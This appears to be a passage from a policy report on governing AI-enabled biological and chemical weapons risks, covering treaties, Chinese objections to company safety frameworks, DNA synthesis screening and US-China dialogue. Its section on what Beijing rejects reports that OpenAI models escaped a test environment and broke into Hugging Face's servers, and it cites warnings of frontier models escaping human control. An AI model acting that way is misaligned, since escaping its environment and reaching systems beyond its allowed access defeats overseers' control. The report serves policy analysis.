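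Such a rule would need to cover the leading countries together. If China alone had kept its best models closed this autumn, Ergo would still have been available, so the lag on Raschka's measure would have risen from 93 days to at most 177. The lag would not have changed if the United States alone had done so, because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

Once a model's weights are public, a treaty can do no more than the developer can to control the copies. GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters fit on a portable hard drive, and inspectors have no practical way to find every drive. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith argues that the BWC rests on the outdated assumption that states develop biological weapons through complex supply chains, whereas open-weight models belong to no state. He is right that the treaty's procedures suit accusations between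 governments, but the national laws that implement it also apply to private individuals, whatever model they use.

Those laws are the main advantage of treaties over developer safeguards here, because laboratory licensing and export checks remain just as strict after someone downloads a model. But these controls vary greatly between countries, and the same model is available in all of them.

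## Chinese objections to company-led safety frameworks, and the replies

Chinese officials and scholars often accuse American AI companies of using safety to protect their lead, but they rarely discuss the companies' safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. Most of their criticism concerns export controls, military AI, or a 12 September 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei calling for slower AI development. Applying that criticism to weapons safeguards therefore requires some inference.

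The most official source is the 2025 arms control white paper from China's State Council Information Office. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026) is an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026) surveys world AI politics, and *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Chinese scholars on Amodei's essay. The scholars do not speak for the government, and Mokry observes that Chinese experts are freer than officials to fill in vague official concepts.

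| Objection | Closest Chinese statement | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms lack the authority to set rules on weapons | In the white paper, China rejects attempts to replace the UN as the forum for arms control | Inferred |
| Rules made by groups of countries cannot replace universal norms | The white paper's chapter on emerging fields | Stated, but about governments |
| Safety serves as a ground for denying technology | The white paper on export controls; scholars on Amodei's essay | Stated |
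| Developers who supply the US military cannot be neutral judges | Zhou on the American military's use of AI | Inferred |
| Other states cannot check secret tests | Qing Yuan on audit standards that countries do not mutually recognise | Inferred |
| Developing countries have no voice | The white paper and Qing Yuan | Stated |

### Authority and universal norms

China objects to "discriminatory and exclusive" rules made by blocs of countries and says such rules must not become an excuse for sanctions. This objection opens a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and military AI. It applies more directly to the Paris Call, which nine countries signed, than to a company's own policy. But a company's policy has even less claim to be universal, so Beijing would presumably object if one became the world's standard for acceptable risk.

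Western critics criticize the companies more directly. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes American AI governance as built on "corporate blueprints, with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels, much as they do for nuclear facilities and pathogen laboratories, instead of letting companies decide which models are dangerous. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

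The companies can reply that they don't need an international mandate to refuse to help someone grow a dangerous virus. A universal norm already bans biological weapons, and refusals support it. Some companies also want governments to take over some of the work of preventing misuse. Amodei has proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for several risks, including bioweapons. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

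This reply works well for refusals, but less well when a company decides how much epidemic risk is acceptable, because an epidemic could spread to countries that have no influence over the company.

The best reply to the call for universal norms is that they take too long to agree on. Qing Yuan concedes that talks on a single global technical standard often take years and that the UN has trouble coordinating them. China does not always wait for universal agreement either. In July 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries, a larger group than the Paris Call's but still a small minority of UN members.

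### Safety as a reason to deny technology

This objection has the best evidence behind it, much of it from Amodei himself. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also used his essay to ask Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

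Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from advanced Chinese open models. Liu Dian of Fudan University told Global Times that stricter testing and outside audits would slow newcomers more than established companies, which can absorb the cost. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned more generally that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm AI governance.

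Some Americans agree about the motive. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

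The best reply to the Chinese scholars is that a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. Outside testers have confirmed that leading models are very good at virology questions. Beijing also regards some American models as serious threats. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

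Global Times also cited a Wall Street Journal observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. That criticism is weaker now that the company has paused general release of new frontier models.

The objection still has force. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a Chinese vaccine laboratory cannot get access by proving that its work is legitimate. A chip embargo also does not stop a poisoner from using an existing model. Developers' safeguards against weapons would be more credible abroad if developers argued for them separately from measures meant to keep China behind in AI.

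### Military customers

Zhou cites foreign press reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. Zhou also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and concludes that the US government is divided over who should control AI. One could easily argue, though Zhou doesn't, that military suppliers are biased judges of weapons risks. When Anthropic searched its records for worrying biological research, it looked at institutions linked to adversarial states, whereas a neutral inspector would also have looked at American military laboratories.

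Neutrality matters much less when the user is a private person. A company can refuse to help a terrorist whether or not it sells software to the Pentagon. Anthropic received the "supply chain risk" label after it refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which is evidence that a supplier can resist its military customer. Neither point helps much when a company accuses scientists who work for a foreign government. Other countries have good reason to treat such an accusation as a lead to investigate rather than a finding.

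*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts Pentagon spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million in 2025, and warns that legal protections written for weapons makers could shield AI companies when their models fail.

### Tests that other countries cannot check

Qing Yuan objects that countries have no basis for recognising each other's algorithm audits, which is a problem of incompatible standards. Western researchers raise the stronger objection, which is about secrecy. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare. Outsiders also see little of how developers respond to worrying findings. The special-access programmes that give vetted users looser safeguards receive less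 consistent testing than ordinary releases.

China is less able to check foreign AI models than the EU or the United States. The EU's regulator can at least demand documents. American evaluators can test China's open-weight models without asking permission, but Chinese evaluators cannot do the same with Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers can reply that detailed results might help an attacker. This justifies some caution even towards governments, since a state with a secret weapons programme would learn a lot from a list of what a model does well. But China could say the same about the United States, so the reply explains the secrecy but gives Beijing no reason to trust the results. Developers currently have a weaker answer to this objection than to the other five, though no Chinese source seems to have raised the objection in full.

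### Countries without a say

According to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan argues that most developing countries therefore have little influence over the agenda or the standards and end up adapting to rules set by others.

Defenders of company safeguards can point out that epidemics often do the most damage where health systems are weak, so poor countries benefit from refusals they had no part in designing. They can add that every member of the Biological Weapons Convention has a say, yet the members have failed for decades to agree on verification. Both points are true, but they don't answer the complaint, because a country that benefits from a safeguard can still reasonably want a say in which of its researchers the safeguard blocks.

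China is an awkward spokesman for these countries because it is one of the two leading AI powers. Its open-weight models are useful to them, but downloading a model gives them no say in how its developer tests it.

### What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese companies have made safety promises much like those of their Western rivals. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Z.ai, signed commitments organised by the government-backed Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The promises are voluntary and, unlike the Seoul commitments, do not require companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

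Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory filled that gap in July 2025 with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should add safeguards and restrict access. Above the red line, it should stop development or deployment. Assessors consider what the model can do, where it will run and who might misuse it.

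The laboratory published test results for Chinese and foreign models the same month. No model crossed a red line, but the researchers could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. They called for more detailed study of how an attack might happen. Anthropic, on the other side of the rivalry, had drawn a similar conclusion from ambiguous evidence about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. The Shanghai results are too old to apply to today's models.

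Individual Chinese companies disclose much less. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, but these mostly measured harmful content and how well the model resisted attempts to get around its refusals. The South China Morning Post reported that month that DeepSeek had also tested for frontier risks such as self-replication and cyberattacks, but had not published the results. Z.ai has likewise said nothing about GLM-5.2's safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are also selective about what they publish, but their system cards contain far more about weapons.

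The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes safety guidelines for model developers.

Chinese scholars also disagree about how useful arms control is as a model for AI. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University warn against copying nuclear controls. They argue that AI works and spreads differently from nuclear technology, and that Cold War thinking overlooks everyone except Washington and Beijing. Their warning doesn't apply directly to the biological and chemical conventions, which govern weapons, not AI, but it is by no means a call for an AI treaty.

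### The *Qiushi* essay

Qing Yuan's essay, published on 16 November 2026, contains an unusually strong warning for such an official journal. It says that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on 27 November.

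*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article cautions that some readers may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and notes that the essay does not call for slowing down. But the essay extends a concern that Chinese regulators have expressed since 2024, and President Xi Jinping said in July that AI must always remain under human control. These statements suggest that Beijing now considers frontier risk a respectable subject, even if it has not decided what to do about it.

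The essay does not mention weapons of mass destruction. Its examples of misuse are faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and electricity systems. It recommends that countries cooperate first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disaster relief and public health monitoring, and leave harder ones for later. Disease monitoring would help to detect a biological attack, but testing models for weapons knowledge is presumably one of the harder subjects. The essay is therefore good evidence that Beijing worries about losing control of AI, but weak evidence that it worries about AI helping a novice make a pathogen.

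### What Beijing rejects

Chinese regulators make companies test chatbots before launch, so China does not reject developer testing as such. In July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), urged leading AI companies to add guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It criticised the United States for leaving too much to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

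That is hard to reconcile with Liu's complaint two months later that stricter testing would hold back newcomers. Some of the criticism is probably opportunistic. But one can consistently hold that companies should test their models, governments should supervise them, and no country should use the results as grounds for restricting another.

American policy gives this position some support. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the White House announced a safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, which was also voluntary. A Chinese official can fairly ask why other countries should rely on promises that Washington does not enforce.

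It is less clear that China wants the UN to supervise the testing. Qing Yuan defends each country's right to choose its own form of AI governance and opposes a single regulatory model. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Beijing seems to want the UN to agree on norms while each government supervises its own developers. That would answer the objection about private authority, but the United States would be no better able to check a test supervised by Beijing than China is to check one run by Anthropic.

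## Designs that join treaty obligations to developer safeguards

Treaties and developer safeguards could support each other if treaties specified what governments must require of AI developers, while the companies kept testing their models and blocking dangerous requests. Five designs would do this in different ways. Most exist only in outline, and none would send international inspectors into an AI company.

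| Design | Legal hook | Who acts | What information flows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC understanding on AI | Article IV, on national measures | Review conference, then each government | Laws and policies, in yearly reports to other members | Nobody, though other members can ask questions |
| AI safeguards in Resolution 1540 reports | Paragraphs 2 and 3, on laws and controls | Each government | Laws, responsible agencies and contact points | 1540 Committee, on paper only |
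| Test results for the treaties' scientists | None that obliges developers | Developers and government testing institutes | Summaries of weapons-related tests | Scientific advisers, who cannot demand more |
| Code of conduct for AI developers | None; funding terms and employment contracts | Universities, companies and investors | Internal records of training and reviews | The institution itself |
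| Minimum tests before open-weight release | National law, under an agreement between the main AI countries | Developers and regulators | Test methods and results | National institutes first, foreign ones after release |

### New duties for governments

The BWC's 2027 review conference could agree that the "necessary measures" in Article IV include oversight of AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. This would not amend the treaty, but international law takes later agreements between a treaty's members into account when interpreting it. BWC members did something similar in 1996. Article I does not list use among the banned activities, but the Fourth Review Conference declared that the article effectively bans it too.

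Each government would then choose its own measures, such as a law that makes developers test their models, and describe them in its yearly confidence-building report, which already has a form for legislation. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) could supply some of these measures. INHR is a civil-society group that co-hosts unofficial talks between American, Chinese and other experts. The group recommends standards for testing general-purpose and biological models before deployment, and wants governments to be able to run such tests themselves. Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Concordia AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and St Petersburg State University endorsed the recommendations.

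Governments would be harder to persuade, and a single BWC member can block an understanding. Countries that American AI companies refuse to serve might cite Article X to demand access to the models in return for their agreement. The agreed wording would probably be vague enough for a government to satisfy it with a page of advice. The understanding would still be worth having, because it would give officials a legal argument for stopping a careless release.

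Governments could use Resolution 1540 to avoid needing consensus among the BWC's 190 members. The 1540 Committee records each country's laws in a table called a matrix. A new row could show whether the country requires AI developers to test for weapons risks, which agency enforces the rule and whom other governments should contact. The committee could probably add the row without a new resolution, though any of its fifteen members could object. Only a few countries have leading AI developers, so good answers from ten governments would be more useful than formulaic ones from 185.

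However, governments rarely update their reports, and the committee cannot check whether a law works. A country could truthfully report a testing law that its regulator has never enforced. The Security Council could instead impose an explicit duty on every state, but that would require nine votes and no veto. Four of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain and France) have leading developers to protect, and the US government has already rejected centralised international control of AI.

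### Test results for the treaties' scientists

Chemistry is the easier place to start, because the OPCW already has a scientific board and a working group on AI, while the BWC's science panel is still a proposal. A developer or government institute would send the scientific advisers a summary of each major test. The summary would include the number of participants, the comparison group's results and the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards, but not the questions or the model's answers.

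Summaries in a common format would let the advisers compare companies and warn governments about new model abilities. If models became good at proposing unlisted nerve agents, for example, CWC members would have a reason to update the schedules sooner.

Advice from the OPCW to developers might be even more valuable. Developers test for chemical risks much less than for biological ones, and the OPCW employs people who have helped to dismantle chemical weapons programmes. These staff could tell developers which skills to test for, and they would not need to see the results.

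No treaty obliges companies to take part, and they might well refuse, since a state with a secret programme could nominate one of the advisers. The BWC lacks the CWC's detailed rules for protecting confidential information. National institutes could keep the documents and let the advisers read them on site. This would reduce leaks but do little to reassure the Chinese government, since an American institute could choose what to show. INHR makes the more modest proposal that BWC members consider a mechanism to give them scientific advice on AI.

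### A code of conduct for AI developers

INHR calls the Tianjin Guidelines a useful precedent for codes of conduct in this field. A code for AI developers would cover the engineers of general chatbots, whom the guidelines probably leave out. It could turn the guidelines' principle of considering security at every stage into a rule that a team must consult a biosecurity specialist before training on viral genomes. It could also turn the principle on publication into a rule that someone outside the team must approve any release of model weights.

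No treaty requires such a code, so funders would have to press developers to adopt it. INHR suggests that investors make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups, and public grant agencies could do the same for universities. A code would add little at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose own frameworks are more demanding. It could do more in university laboratories and small firms that build biological models, very few of which have any safeguards. But it would not reach a developer who works without a funder or an employer.

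### Minimum tests before an open-weight release

The United States, China and the EU could agree that no company on their territory may publish a powerful model's weights until the model passes a common set of tests. Each would need its own law to enforce this. The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a law. China could use export licences or its promised AI law, and the United States would probably need an act of Congress.

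The developer would remove the model's refusals and train it further on relevant science, then test its ability to plan and troubleshoot. INHR recommends testing models together with the tools and robots they can control, and using harmless substitutes for any experiment that might create something dangerous. A national institute would repeat the tests with questions the developer had never seen. If the model failed, the developer could keep the weights private, or remove the dangerous knowledge and try again.

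Unusually, this design would let rivals check each other without inspectors, by downloading the published weights and running their own tests. Each country could keep its test questions secret and share only its methods. However, a foreign institute would discover cheating only after the release. The checks would deter cheating only if getting caught had consequences, such as foreign observers at the company's next tests.

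The countries would also have to agree on a limit, preferably a fixed level of model ability. If Kimi K3.1 Pro can already give novices meaningful help with known weapons, a limit at that level would restrict new developers while everyone continued to use Kimi. A limit on models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons would offer more protection.

Most of the burden would fall on China, because its best models are open and America's best are closed. Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as similar tests for closed American models or a way for Chinese vaccine laboratories to qualify for vetted access. The idea has some Chinese support. The text that Concordia AI and the Tianjin centre endorsed asks governments to consider when to limit access to the weights of models with dangerous abilities. The wording is weak, but a co-author of Z.ai's safety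 framework accepted it.

### DNA synthesis screening

An AI model can design a gene but cannot make one, and most laboratories order DNA from specialised suppliers. These suppliers can therefore stop a dangerous project even if the person planning it used a model with no safeguards.

When a customer submits a DNA sequence, the supplier's software compares short stretches of it with databases of known genes. It flags the order if a stretch matches a regulated pathogen or toxin more closely than anything harmless. It can also compare the protein the DNA would produce, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. Dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so many matches are innocent, and a biologist reviews flagged orders.

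The supplier also confirms that the customer exists and works at the institution named in the order, that the delivery address belongs to a laboratory, and that the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence. If it is not satisfied, it can refuse the order and, in the United States, contact the FBI.

| Place | Main rules | Must suppliers screen? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Health department guidance of 2023; a 2024 framework for federally funded buyers, which Trump ordered officials to replace in May 2025 | No, the guidance is voluntary |
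| EU | European Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Only once the European Parliament and member governments adopt it |
| Britain | Government guidance of October 2024 | No, the guidance is voluntary |
| China | Biosecurity Law on research; export licences for genetic material from listed pathogens | No specific duty for domestic orders |

Trump gave officials 90 days to replace the American framework, but they missed the deadline. Federal policy has therefore been weakest in an area where the government's own AI Action Plan called for stronger checks.

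Many suppliers screen anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that includes American and Chinese firms, have said that they represent about 80% of the market. This figure overstates the protection, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier and can look for it. Screening also costs money, so careful suppliers may lose customers to cheaper ones.

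Even suppliers that screen orders can miss dangerous ones. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved test. One reason is that suppliers do not routinely compare orders with each other, so none sees everything a customer is buying. Laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on desktop machines, which may have no screening.

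AI also makes screening harder, because a redesigned protein may work like a known toxin without resembling it closely enough to trigger an alarm. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins on a computer. Screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. An attacker could still search among the remaining 3%, but finding one that worked would require making and testing candidates, which takes considerable skill.

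The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is most specific on this point. It calls for mandatory screening of both orders and customers, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". That phrase makes the idea easier for the Chinese and US governments to accept, but it would also let each set its own standard, so an attacker could order from the more lenient country. INHR's text goes further by naming the makers of desktop machines as well as suppliers.

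Mandatory screening is probably the most practical proposal for joint action. Neither country would have to reveal anything about its AI models, and both already have firms that know how to screen. Governments could present it as a way to carry out Article IV of the BWC and Resolution 1540. Screening would not stop someone who steals a pathogen or collects one from nature, and it does not cover chemicals.

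### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to launch talks on AI safety. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China a reason to reveal little.

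China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel.

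On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue at their meeting in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government came to discussing developer safeguards. A week later, neither had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

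It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue, which officials, not presidents, would normally attend.

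These public statements also do not mention biological or chemical misuse. Unofficial talks have gone further. In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman discuss shared American and Chinese concerns about AI-enabled biological risks, drawing on Edelman's seven years in such a dialogue. The officials could take up the subject with little preparation, since the CACDA-NTI statement already contains wording on DNA screening. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

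### A suspected plot in another country

Suppose investigators at an AI company in California find that a user abroad has spent three weeks planning to make a toxin and release it in a public building. The user has no connection to any government. Several laws and treaties apply, but they leave a gap at the start.

| Step | Duty today | What a combined system would add |
|---|---|---|
| Company tells its own government | Usually none before anyone is harmed | A report within 24 hours of finding a specific plan |
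| That government warns the user's government | Early warning under UN Security Council Resolution 1373, if the plan is terrorism | Named contact points that answer at any hour |
| Authorities alert DNA suppliers | None | A confidential request to hold the suspect's orders |
| Governments inform treaty bodies | None for a private plot | A yearly count of cases and outcomes, without names |

The company can close the account at once, but calling the FBI first might be better. A sudden ban could warn the user, who might destroy evidence or switch to an open-weight model. California's law does not require a report at this stage, so the call would be voluntary. American privacy law restricts what communications providers may disclose, but lets them give messages to American authorities in an emergency that threatens life. How far that law covers chatbots is unsettled. The emergency exception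 does not extend to foreign police, which is another reason to start with the FBI.

Once the FBI knows about a plot like this one, the American government already has an international duty to warn other governments. Resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to help prevent terrorist acts by giving other states early warning. The 1997 treaty on terrorist bombings, which also covers attacks with biological agents and toxins, obliges its members to exchange verified information. The weakness in this arrangement is that the company may never tell its government about the plot.

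A new reporting duty for AI companies would close that gap and would need only national legislation. The duty should cover only specific plans, because if it covered every alarming question, the authorities would receive thousands of reports about students and novelists. The national contact point on AI and biology that INHR proposes would give companies a clear place to send their reports.

The first warning to the other government should contain the user's identity, login and payment details, any delivery addresses, and a short account of the plan and how far it has got. It should leave out the model's technical answers, which could help another attacker, and any explanation of how the company detected the user. Police who need the full conversations for a trial can request them through a legal assistance treaty. These requests can take months, so they are of little use for stopping an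 attack.

The authorities, not the AI company, should decide whether to alert DNA suppliers. A company that sent suppliers a list of suspects could ruin an innocent scientist's career, and the scientist would have no obvious way to appeal.

If a Chinese company detected an American misusing its model, the information would have to go through the Chinese government, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. If an American company detected a Chinese user doing the same, the US government might hesitate to name the user to the Chinese authorities, fearing that they would punish the person for other reasons or take over useful research. The new incident channel could carry such warnings, since Bessent wants each side to be able to alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. But neither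 government has said that misuse by a private person would count as such an incident.

The system fails if the user works for a government laboratory, because the contact point would then be warning the suspect's employer. Some of the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026 may have worked for such laboratories. A government that learns of such work from a company can share the report with allies, ask for consultations under Article V of the BWC or complain to the Security Council. Each successive step would reveal more about the evidence, and none would give inspectors access to the laboratory.

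### Is an agreement realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis (2026) describes calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that countries negotiate seriously only when they share a fear and agree that they must act on it. The Cuban Missile Crisis created that fear about nuclear weapons, but nothing comparable has happened with AI. He also thinks that every additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN is the wrong place to begin and companies should not negotiate as equals of states.

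Lewis suspects that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress. In past arms talks, he writes, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. Both countries could propose similarly one-sided limits on AI, because a limit on open-weight models would mostly restrict China, while one based on computing power would restrict the United States more. A workable agreement would probably need to include both limits.

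Others draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of a crisis. On the day Trump and Xi met in Washington, Paxton wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative that, if the companies' reports were correct, the two leaders must start work on AI and bioweapons immediately. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

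Later events have only partly supported Lewis. He wrote in August that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States, and within a month the two had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. But the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the public results do not mention bioweapons. Trump also said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

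Governments agreed to the BWC without a biological equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis, so agreement does not require a shared fright. But they left out verification, which fits Lewis's view that countries without a shared fear will not accept serious constraints.

Lewis is less convincing about the danger. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He overlooks the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's germ attacks on China before and during the Second World War. The difficulties he describes also deter armies more than they deter a person who does not care who gets infected.

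Lewis's strongest point is about the number of participants. The main AI countries could agree on tests for open-weight models among themselves, because few countries produce the best ones. This would not work for DNA screening, since a careless supplier in any country can sell to an attacker. But his argument does not rule out every design that joins the two routes. Company reporting, contact points and DNA screening can all begin with national laws, and Lewis himself asks what could supplement existing agreements such as the BWC.

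On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Lewis considers this format the least promising. A year is very short, since the BWC working group could not finish a report in three years. The United States would also resist independent oversight. But a UN framework would give a say to countries that have no leading AI companies, and the UN could use it to ask all countries to appoint a contact point and make DNA suppliers screen their orders. The tests for advanced models would probably have to come from a smaller group.
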